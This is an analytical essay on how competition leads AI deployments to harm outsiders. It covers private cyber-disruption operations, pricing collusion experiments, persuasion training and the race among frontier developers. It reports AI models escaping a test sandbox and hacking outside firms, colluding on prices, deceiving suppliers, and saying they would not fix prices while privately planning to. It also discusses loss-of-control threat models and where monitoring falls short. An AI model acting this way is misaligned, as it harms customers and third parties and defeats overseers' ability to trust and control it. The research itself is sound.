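The programme targets criminals, so the White House memorandum excludes any group that is "an institutional part of a foreign government" or "wholly operated" under a government's direction. Officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

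The word "wholly" matters because some criminals allegedly work for a state as well as for themselves. The US Treasury has said that Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the Russian gang Evil Corp, worked for the FSB, Russia's security service, and carried out projects for the state while his organisation stole for profit. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two FSB officers with directing and protecting the criminals who had broken into Yahoo, and said that one of those criminals also ran intrusions for his own gain. Groups like these could well be legitimate targets under the memorandum's wording. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reads the text as forbidding attacks on "state-associated groups", but the text's exclusion is narrower.

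Other countries also present difficult cases. CSIS notes that North Korean state hackers steal money to evade sanctions and that some Chinese hackers commit crimes on the side. US authorities say several politicians profit from the scam centres of Southeast Asia, and the law firm Steptoe asks at what point these centres would count as state-controlled.

Some of this breadth may be deliberate. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) suggests that the presumption may signal a priority on disrupting proxies whose links to a state are hard to prove. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Defense One that Washington could use it to make Russia choose between admitting its relationship with a gang and letting the gang take the damage.

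Suppose, as an invented example, that companies propose 100 groups as targets, 20 of which are wholly state-run, and that American intelligence can clearly establish this for 10 of the 20. Under the presumption, the directors reject those 10 and approve the other 90, made up of 80 criminal groups and 10 state-run ones. If the burden of proof were reversed, a group would be off limits unless clear intelligence showed it to be independent. If such intelligence existed for half of the 80 criminal groups, the directors would approve those 40 and no state-run groups.

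| Rule | Criminal groups approved | State-run groups approved |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the group is not state-run | 80 | 10 |
| Assume it is state-run | 40 | 0 |

On these figures, the presumption doubles the number of gangs the programme can reach. That is a large benefit to the gangs' victims, and a government devoted to its own citizens could reasonably adopt the presumption. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on what happens when a company breaks into a state's network by mistake.

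### Why defenders break into other people's networks

A defender who stays inside her own network sees an attack only when it arrives. If she gets into the attacker's machines, she may learn who the next victims are and what tools the attacker has ready, and she may be able to disable those tools before the attacker uses them. This access takes time to build, so she has to start before she knows she will need it.

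The political scientist Ben Buchanan called the result "the cybersecurity dilemma" in his 2017 book of that name. States have honest defensive reasons to break into each other's networks, but whoever finds the intruder sees only that someone has got in. The same foothold would let the intruder copy files, wipe the machines or sabotage a rival's AI project. A cautious government has to prepare for the worst of these, perhaps by breaking into the intruder's own networks. Jervis's householder could put bars on the windows without entering anyone else's house, but this kind of defence involves breaking into another state's network.

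The definitions in the White House memorandum contain this ambiguity. Surveillance operations include the collection of information "that can be used for future Cyber Effects Operations". The programme's rules would therefore support a foreign official who found an American company in his network and assumed that it was preparing an attack. Intelligence services have long faced this problem. Axios' *Editing Russia out of the U.S. cyber playbook* (2025), which covered a pause in American planning against Russia, noted that it is nearly impossible to separate intelligence-gathering from planning cyber operations.

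Governments also find it harder to reassure each other about cyber operations than about armies. A government can invite foreign observers to a military exercise, but if it admits to having secret access to a network, it loses that access.

States have been breaking into each other's computers for decades, though, and no known intrusion has started a war. Governments expect to be spied on, and most have responded to discovered intrusions by cleaning up their networks and complaining. But most of that experience comes from professional intelligence services, which know something of each other's habits. It is a less reliable guide to a programme in which contractors do the work, perhaps using AI agents.

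### A hypothetical operation

Suppose a foreign gang has locked the patient records of several clinics in Ohio and is demanding a ransom. An American company in the programme traces the gang to servers abroad.

1. **Proposal.** The company asks to watch the gang's network with an AI agent and then disable it. The gang changes servers every few days, so a list of machines would be out of date before anyone signed it. The company instead describes the target as any machine that runs the gang's control software.

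2. **Approval.** Officials ask the intelligence agencies about the gang and check that no other American operation is under way in the same place. Two reports hint that the gang's leader has done jobs for his country's security service, but neither is clear. The presumption therefore applies, and the directors approve the operation in writing. Human review slows the operation most at this step. CSIS warns that sorting state hackers from criminals could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have gone. Officials under that pressure have an easy way out, because it is much quicker to establish that clear intelligence is missing than to find out who the gang works for.

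3. **Search.** The agent enters the first server and follows its connections. Many of the machines it finds belong to innocent businesses, since criminals routinely work through hijacked servers. A few belong to the security service, which has borrowed the gang's software for its own spying. They run the control software, so they match the approved description.

A person could check each machine before the agent goes further. If the agent finds a new machine every 30 seconds and a careful check takes 20 minutes, the company would need 40 reviewers to keep up with one agent. It will be tempted to have people check only a sample, or only the machines that appear to be American.

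4. **Effects.** The agent disables the software on every matching machine at once, because going one by one would warn the gang. A final human check here would catch the mistake only if the reviewer recognised the security service's machines among hundreds of others.

5. **Discovery.** The security service finds that an intruder has copied its files and then shut down some of its systems. Its officers trace the intrusion to an American company with a government contract. They cannot see the approval letter, and would have little reason to believe it if they could. Washington can explain that it took them for criminals, but a government that had attacked them on purpose would offer the same explanation.

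This example meets the condition that the AI does roughly what the actor intends. The agent does what the company and the directors told it to do, and a version with fewer faults would have followed the description more closely and still hit the same machines.

The weakest part of the threat model is the foreign government's response, which would most likely be to protest or quietly hack an American target. Daniel told Defense One that an accidental strike on clandestine intelligence personnel could have much greater consequences than one on ordinary criminals, and Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, thought companies could "paint the target on themselves". The law firms Steptoe and Crowell both expect retaliation to reach private businesses, which could leave the clinics in Ohio worse off than before.

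An error rate that is tolerable when people do the work can become dangerous when machines do far more of it. In the earlier example, the presumption let through 10 state-run groups. Suppose each of those mistakes has a 1% chance of causing a serious international crisis, independently of the others. The chance of at least one crisis is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If AI agents made operations so cheap that the programme ran ten times as many, with the same error rate, there would be 100 such mistakes and the chance would rise to 63%. The 1% is a guess, and crises are not really independent, since officials might end the programme after the first one.

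### Autonomous agents and the loss of control

Some attackers already use AI in this way. Just Security lists three cases. In an espionage operation that Anthropic described in November 2025, a China-linked group used the company's Claude model with little human input. The other two are a month-long theft of data from Mexican government agencies and an attack on Taiwan in August 2026.

In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published a report on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". These systems could run whole operations on their own at the level of a sophisticated criminal group, and possibly of an intelligence agency. The institute argues that operators could lose control of an agent if it pursued aims of its own, if an adversary took it over, or if several agents interacted badly. The Just Security article, whose author works at the same institute,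 adds that an agent out of control during a government operation could harm bystanders, interfere with other American operations, or set off an escalation that ends in direct military confrontation.

In a 2025 paper on what they call military AI cyber agents, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argued that autonomous cyber weapons could plausibly cause a catastrophe by attacking critical infrastructure. They recommended political agreements, defensive AI and systems that can keep running without computers.

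An incident in July 2026 shows that loss of control is already a danger. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including a prototype meant only for internal use, in a sealed environment. Despite OpenAI's precautions, the models got out, found and exploited many previously unknown flaws, and broke into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Just Security calls this a "dogged pursuit" of a narrow test task.

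The Hugging Face incident and the hypothetical operation would look similar to the owner of a hacked server, but they call for different remedies. OpenAI's models did something that nobody intended, so better containment or better-behaved models would have prevented it. The agent in the hypothetical stayed within its orders. Just Security proposes eight safeguards for AI operations under the programme, including tests on simulated networks, real-time monitoring, a way to shut the agent down, and tamper-proof logs. An agent that followed its orders into the security service's network could still pass the tests, and monitoring would show it doing what the directors had approved. The proposal to limit targets to groups where the benefit of action clearly outweighs the risk would help most.

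CSIS, which supports the programme, suggests two ways of doing something similar. The government could give companies a list of permitted targets and the intelligence behind it, or it could begin with a pilot project, such as seizing the digital wallets in which criminals keep their cryptocurrency. Seizing a wallet takes a gang's money without disabling a machine that might belong to somebody else.

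The two kinds of failure can combine. Crowell warns that autonomous tools will quickly outpace human oversight and make it more likely that an operation exceeds its approved limits. Fewer operations would count as breaches if those limits were broader, so a company worried about losing its bond has a reason to ask for broad limits.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

A defensive programme can also harm outsiders if someone steals its tools. The best-known case involves the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an intruder take over a computer across a network, and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. The agency kept the flaw secret for years because the tool would have stopped working once Microsoft fixed it.

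In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. Within a month, hackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used it in WannaCry, a program that spread from computer to computer, locked files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and forced the shipping company Maersk to rebuild its computer network. A White House estimate put NotPetya's total damage at about $10 billion, 10,000 times the minimum bond in the 2026 programme.

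The case fits the subject only in part, because it involved no AI and the attackers were clearly malicious. The NSA also shares the blame with the many organisations that had not installed a patch Microsoft released two months before WannaCry. NotPetya also spread using passwords collected from infected machines, so it would have done some damage even without EternalBlue.

The NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret created an externality even before anyone stole the tool. The agency got the intelligence, while the risk of a theft fell on every Windows user in the world and on others who had no say, such as patients in English hospitals.

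The 2026 programme creates the same kind of risk in more places. Companies that break into foreign computers will often need to exploit flaws that the software's maker has not fixed, and the clinics they protect may run the same software. Each contractor with a tool for exploiting such a flaw is another target for thieves. The public text of the memorandum has no rule on when a company must report a flaw to the maker.

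### Whether AI favours defenders

AI could also reduce the need to break into other people's networks. A model that finds flaws can help a software maker repair them before criminals discover them. These repairs don't threaten foreign governments, so they are much closer to Jervis's example of bars on the windows, which protect a home without endangering anyone else.

Anthropic tried to give defenders this advantage in April 2026. It decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to everyone because it judged the model to be much better at hacking than earlier ones. Instead, it created a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software.

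The evidence on how much this helped is mixed. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Working exploits help defenders see which flaws are urgent, but attackers need them, so this result is awkward for the defensive case.

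Defenders also had only a short head start. On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Organisations had roughly as long to install Microsoft's patch before WannaCry struck. If they install patches no faster now, a model that finds more flaws will lengthen the list of uninstalled patches, and attackers can study each patch to find the flaw it fixes. AI would favour defenders more clearly if it also sped up the testing and installation of patches.

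Access to the best models does not stay on the defensive side either. According to Just Security, reporting in June suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. This account is second-hand and cautious, and it does not establish what the agency did with the model. But foreign governments can act on such a report without proof. They know that US government hackers have wanted such tools before, and that a list of unrepaired flaws can be as useful to an attacker as to the engineer repairing them.

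## Economic competition: experiments with AI that sets prices and wins customers

Companies face competitive pressures much like those on states. The harm is usually smaller, and it is easier to study because researchers can simulate a market as often as they like. In most of the experiments in this section, someone gives an AI an ordinary commercial goal, such as earning more or winning more customers, and other people are harmed as a result. The results are small-scale evidence that the mechanism exists, and none of them comes close to a catastrophe.

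Pricing is the best-studied example. Economists worry that pricing software could lead to collusion, in which competing sellers keep prices higher than competition would allow. Collusion can be an explicit agreement, as in a cartel, or it can be tacit, with each seller keeping its price high because it has learned that the others would match any cut.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

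In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple learning programs can arrive at tacit collusion by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, tracks how profitable each has been in each situation, and gradually favours the best. Each program was designed only to maximise its own profit, and the programs could communicate only through the prices they set. They still ended up charging more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the other did too, and both prices then rose again over several rounds.

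Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later reused the same simulated market, and its numbers show why punishment works. If seller 1 charges *p₁* and seller 2 charges *p₂*, the number of units that seller 1 sells in a round is

*q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)*

The final 1 stands for customers' option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so seller 1's profit is *(p₁ − 1) × q₁*. The competitive price is 1.47: if both sellers charge it, neither can earn more by changing its own price. A monopolist who owned both businesses would charge 1.92. The formula gives these profits per round, rounded to whole numbers:

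| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| Seller 1 cuts to 1.66, seller 2 stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |

If they met only once, seller 1 would cut its price and earn 41 instead of 34. But suppose they set prices every day, and seller 2 answers any cut by charging 1.47 the next day before going back to 1.92. Seller 1 cuts its price on Monday and earns 41. On Tuesday the most it can earn is 22, by also charging 1.47. On Wednesday both return to 1.92 and earn 34. Seller 1 earns 97 over the three days, but it would have earned 102 if it had left its price alone. One day of punishment therefore makes the cut unprofitable, and the return to high prices gives seller 1 a reason not to cut again.

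This arrangement raises the price customers pay by about 30% and cuts the two sellers' combined sales from 94 units to 73, so some people who would have bought at the competitive price go without.

The faster seller 2 responds, the less seller 1 gains from a price cut. If seller 2 took a week to notice the cut, seller 1 would gain 7 a day for seven days, and seller 2 would need to hold the low price for five days to cancel that gain. If seller 2 used software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes, seller 1 would gain almost nothing. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing collusion between AI agents, notes that automated repricing is already widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so much of the competition there is between programs.

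Sceptics doubted that Q-learning would cause trouble in practice. The programs needed a long and costly training period, and a competitor who understood them could easily exploit them.

### The experiment with language models

Large language models remove the first of those obstacles because they come already trained. Fish and colleagues gave each of two competing sellers its own copy of GPT-4 and ran the market for 300 rounds. In each round, the model received its production cost, a price ceiling, its notes from the previous round, and the last 100 rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits. It then explained its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. Nobody told it that its competitor was a computer program, and the instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

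The researchers instructed every model to maximise the user's long-run profit as its main goal. They then added one of two endings, either of which a shopkeeper could easily write. The "profit" ending repeated the main goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting" ending encouraged risky experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

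Both versions produced prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. The undercutting version led to an average price of about 1.69, 15% above that level. The profit version led to even higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 the team repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, which charged 1.79 on average.

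To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set the price again, which would be impossible with human managers. The new prices were higher by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. So what the models write about price wars affects the prices they set, and avoiding price wars is part of the explanation.

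It may be a larger part than actual punishment. When one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was on average only about 1 cent lower in the next round with the profit ending, and a fifth of a cent lower with the undercutting ending. This response is far milder than the rule in the worked example, and on that example's figures, a seller who kept undercutting such an opponent would still come out ahead. When the researchers paired a model with the profit ending against one with the undercutting ending, the undercutter did earn more.

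This is some comfort to customers, because a firm that looked closely at its results would have a reason to change its instructions. But the experiment suggests that customers would still pay about 15% too much if both firms switched to the undercutting ending.

Economic theory predicts that sellers who care less about the future will collude less, so Fish and colleagues told the models to prefer profit sooner rather than later. Prices hardly moved, and the models wrote about price wars more often. A direct instruction worked better. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical "patient" agents, which give future profits a lot of weight, kept prices high, but that prices fell when the agents were told to avoid collusion, without being told how. Mixing different kinds of agents also reduced collusion, although differences in model size alone did little. But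 somebody has to think of adding the instruction, and a firm that adds it may give up profit.

### Petrol stations and rents

A simulated market with two sellers and a fixed demand formula leaves out most of what happens in a real one. The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and three other economists found that profit margins rose after stations adopted it, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This pattern is consistent with weaker competition, because software that merely helped owners understand their customers should also have raised margins at stations with no rivals nearby. The evidence is limited because the economists could not see who had bought the software and inferred adoption from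 sudden changes in how stations set prices.

The most important American case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, arguing that it used confidential data from competing landlords and so helped them raise rents together. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports further allegations, including features designed to limit rent cuts and meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

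The U.S. Department of Justice and RealPage settled in November 2025. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. According to ProPublica, RealPage agreed to stop offering software that relies on competitors' nonpublic data and to end the surveys that gathered it. The Department also required a court-appointed monitor. Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026.

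Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court has approved the settlements, citing a 15 October filing. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who is right. A separate suit by the District of Columbia remains open, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

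People on opposite sides think the federal settlement changed little. The law firm Taft advised landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could "shrug this off" and carry on mostly as usual. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* said the settlement gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". Another law firm, Reed Smith, took the settlement more seriously, pointing to its limits on data and the required redesign of pricing features.

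The ban on nonpublic data would make no difference in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, because each model received only its competitor's prices, which any shopper can see, and its own sales and profits.

### Training models to win an audience

A firm can also use AI to write its advertising and then train the AI on what sells. El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects honesty in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title comes from a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, in which the ancient god Moloch stands for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value.

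El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write three kinds of text: sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon descriptions, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about real news articles. A model wrote two versions for each item. Then 20 invented people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both versions and chose between them.

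The simpler training method trained the model to write more like the version most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning preceding it. The other method, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. A salesperson might learn more from customers' reasons than from just a yes or no. The instructions told the models to stay truthful throughout.

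El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on items not used in training. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for falsehoods. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of wins minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
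| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The falsehoods were often minor. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone, and a post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media increased too, from a very low starting point.

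These results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%. That is Qwen's increase, from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter. The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The deception figure is based on very few messages. El and Zou ran their check three times, and in two of those runs the trained and untrained Llama had identical rates of misrepresentation.

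They also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by life stories. The trained models won about as often as before, or more often. Populism and misleading sales pitches increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The results suggest that training for approval can make a model less honest, though how much depends heavily on the model and the audience.

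A more basic limitation is that simulated shoppers read a pitch once and choose. A real customer who receives a plastic watch case can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou accept that real people might penalise invented claims. They also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. But these people were also choosing between descriptions, without buying or using anything. The test confirms that the pitches became more attractive, but not that the false claims would keep winning sales once customers had discovered them.

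### Newer models running a business

More recent evidence about current models comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its main simulation, a model receives $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a year. In another version, several models run machines at the same location.

How readily the models collude varies a lot from one release to the next. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often. The trend then reversed with Claude Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Cartels did not always hold. In a game described in Vending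 Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

In the September results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded, but all of them deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four competitive games, while Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5 despite its deception.

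These simulations are richer than the pricing experiments, since the models can negotiate and write emails, but the goal is less ordinary. A profile of the company, *Andon Labs*, quotes instructions from an earlier competitive test that included a threat to shut down all but the most profitable agents. Few managers would write that to an employee, and the threat may well encourage a model to treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is allowed.

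### How well the experiments fit the three conditions

Of these experiments, the ones on pricing best show how well-meaning firms could cause harm. Fish and colleagues point out that several merchants could each adopt a language model in good faith and still end up overcharging their customers. The harm doesn't depend on a fault in the software, because the AI does what its owner wants, which is to earn more in the long run. A model that made fewer mistakes might avoid prices above the monopoly level, but it would have no reason to return to the competitive price.

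A firm's customers are also its constituents, so a firm that overcharges them is well-meaning only toward its shareholders. People who can no longer afford to buy at all are fully outsiders.

Deceptive selling is harder to classify. El and Zou call it misalignment, and they are probably right about the silicone claim for the watch case. An honest retailer doesn't want false advertising, and even a cynical one doesn't want the refunds. Without the fault, most of the harm would disappear, so this example fails the second condition. The same test gives a different result for the vaguer claim that the case used "high-quality materials", which came from the simpler training method. Many firms would be happy with that claim, and with a campaign statement that frightens voters without saying anything false. The persuasion experiments described earlier are consistent with this, since pushing a model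 to persuade also made it less accurate.

The experiments cannot measure the size of the harm. They show higher prices in a simulated market and, at most, about three more false or misleading messages in every hundred. The settlement with renters was large, at nearly $360 million, but that is the amount agreed to end a lawsuit and does not measure how much the software raised rents. If the allegations about meetings and features that limited rent cuts are true, RealPage and its clients were not acting innocently.

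### Whether existing law is enough

Economists and lawyers can reasonably reply that markets have always tempted firms to overcharge and exaggerate, and that societies have long used competition law, consumer protection and the threat of a bad reputation to restrain them. The RealPage litigation supports this view. Prosecutors had a company to sue, and renters won money without anyone passing a law about AI. High prices also attract new sellers, who can undercut the old ones.

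The reply is strongest for deceptive advertising. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, and the commission doesn't need to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone. A company cannot escape liability by saying that its AI wrote the advertisement. Buyers also quickly discover many false claims. Protection against political disinformation and misleading news posts is weaker, because the people who believe them may never learn the truth and have bought nothing they could return. OpenAI provided one private safeguard by refusing to let El and Zou train a model on election content, but they met no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

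Tacit collusion is a much harder problem. American law forbids agreements to fix prices, but sellers who simply watch each other and avoid cutting prices do not break this law. Courts accepted this partly because tacit collusion among people is difficult to sustain. Landlords who used RealPage's software shared a supplier, pooled their data and signed contracts with RealPage, so prosecutors could at least look for an agreement. In the experiment with GPT-4, there was no agreement to find. Reputation also does little to prevent tacit collusion, because a customer who sees two similar prices cannot tell that both are too high.

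Intent is just as hard to establish. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, as a cautious merchant might, whether using it would lead to collusion, and it promised that it would not. According to NeuronFeed's summary of Andon Labs' tests, Fable 5 replied to an invitation to join a cartel that it would never agree to fix prices, while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An investigator who read only the emails would take the refusal as evidence of innocence.

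Unlike people who silently match a rival's price, language models leave written reasoning that could help investigators. But investigators would have to read a great deal of it. In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war. The reasons a model writes down are also not always its real ones.

Enforcers can respond by expecting more of companies. A senior Justice Department official said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and argued that a firm must understand how its pricing technology works. A firm could partly do this by running its pricing model against a copy of itself before using it. To interpret the results, it would still need to know the competitive price. Fish and colleagues could calculate that price because they had written the demand formula, but a landlord or a petrol station has to estimate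 it from prices that software may already have raised.

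## The race among developers who each believe they are the safer one

The companies that build the most powerful AI models, often called frontier developers, compete fiercely. This competition puts pressure on safety, because testing a model takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. Several of these companies exist because their founders thought the technology was dangerous and did not trust the people already building it.

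### How the danger became a reason to build

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men and several others founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. In a September 2017 email, also in the court record, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work). They also objected to Musk's plans for OpenAI, because those could have given Musk the same power.

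Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls expecting that a carefully run company could make AI across the whole industry less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives a second reason, that refusing to build the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Musk started xAI in 2023, a few months after signing a letter that called for a six-month pause, and Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Distrust of the existing developers has helped produce at least four new ones since 2015.

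### The argument in four premises

The founders' reasoning comes down to something like this:

1. Somebody will soon build very powerful AI, whatever we do.
2. How dangerous it is depends heavily on who builds it and how.
3. We would build it more carefully than the developer we would displace.
4. Our entry will not make the others faster or more careless by enough to cancel the benefit.

Therefore we should build it, and stay near the front.

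The argument is sound for a single firm that is right on all four points. Suppose a careless company is working alone and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A careful newcomer, whose own AI would carry a 10% risk, joins and has an even chance of finishing first. The overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition leads both companies to cut their testing, adding 6 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk becomes 21%, the average of 26% and 16%. The newcomer's entry has then raised the overall risk from 20% to 21%, even though the newcomer is still much safer than its rival.

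The argument has further problems when every firm accepts it. Premise 1, that powerful AI is inevitable, is then partly a prediction about what other firms will do, and those firms are relying on the same premise. If five developers would each stop once the other four did, powerful AI is inevitable only because all five think it is. Premise 3 can be true of several firms at once, since each only needs to be better than the one it displaces, but only one firm can be the safest. Founders also see much more of their own precautions than of their rivals'.

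OpenAI anticipated part of this problem in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The promise works only if OpenAI admits that a rival is both ahead and careful enough. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing hard when Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged Anthropic to be winning the race.

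### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the problem. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is *c − s*, so precautions slow the team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

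Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the version in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* × *s* to the team. Against this, there is a 1 in *n* chance that it would have won anyway, and then it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The team keeps cutting until gain and loss balance:

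*e × s / μ = 1 / n*, so *s = μ / (e × n)*

If the result is above 1, the team takes full precautions. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity, but rises with a larger μ because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when each knows every team's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2.

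| | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Comparisons between rows are more useful than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts because nobody knows the real value of μ or *e*. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, so founders who responded to a dangerous race by adding a team may have made it more dangerous. However, if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters enough, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

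The model doesn't include the belief that one's rival is careless, but it is easy to add. If two teams with μ = 2 and no enmity each knew the other was careful, both would take full precautions. Suppose instead that each wrongly believes the other will take none, and so expects certain disaster if the other wins. Each team then does best by maximising its chance of winning times its safety, *s* × (2 − *s*)²/8, which peaks at *s* = 2/3. Both teams cut their precautions by a third, and the world runs a 33% risk of disaster.

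In this model, a disaster happens because the AI fails. If perfect software would have prevented it, the case does not meet the second of the three conditions, that the AI does roughly what its owner intends. The race is better understood as a reason well-meaning firms might release misaligned systems, which puts it several steps before the disaster in the kind of causal chain Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

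### Why more information can raise the risk

The most surprising result in the table is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about each other. They then have little reason to make a small cut in safety, because with two teams and μ = 2, a cut of 0.1 changes the winner only about 5% of the time. But a team that knows it is 0.05 behind would be certain to overtake with the same cut, unless the leader responded.

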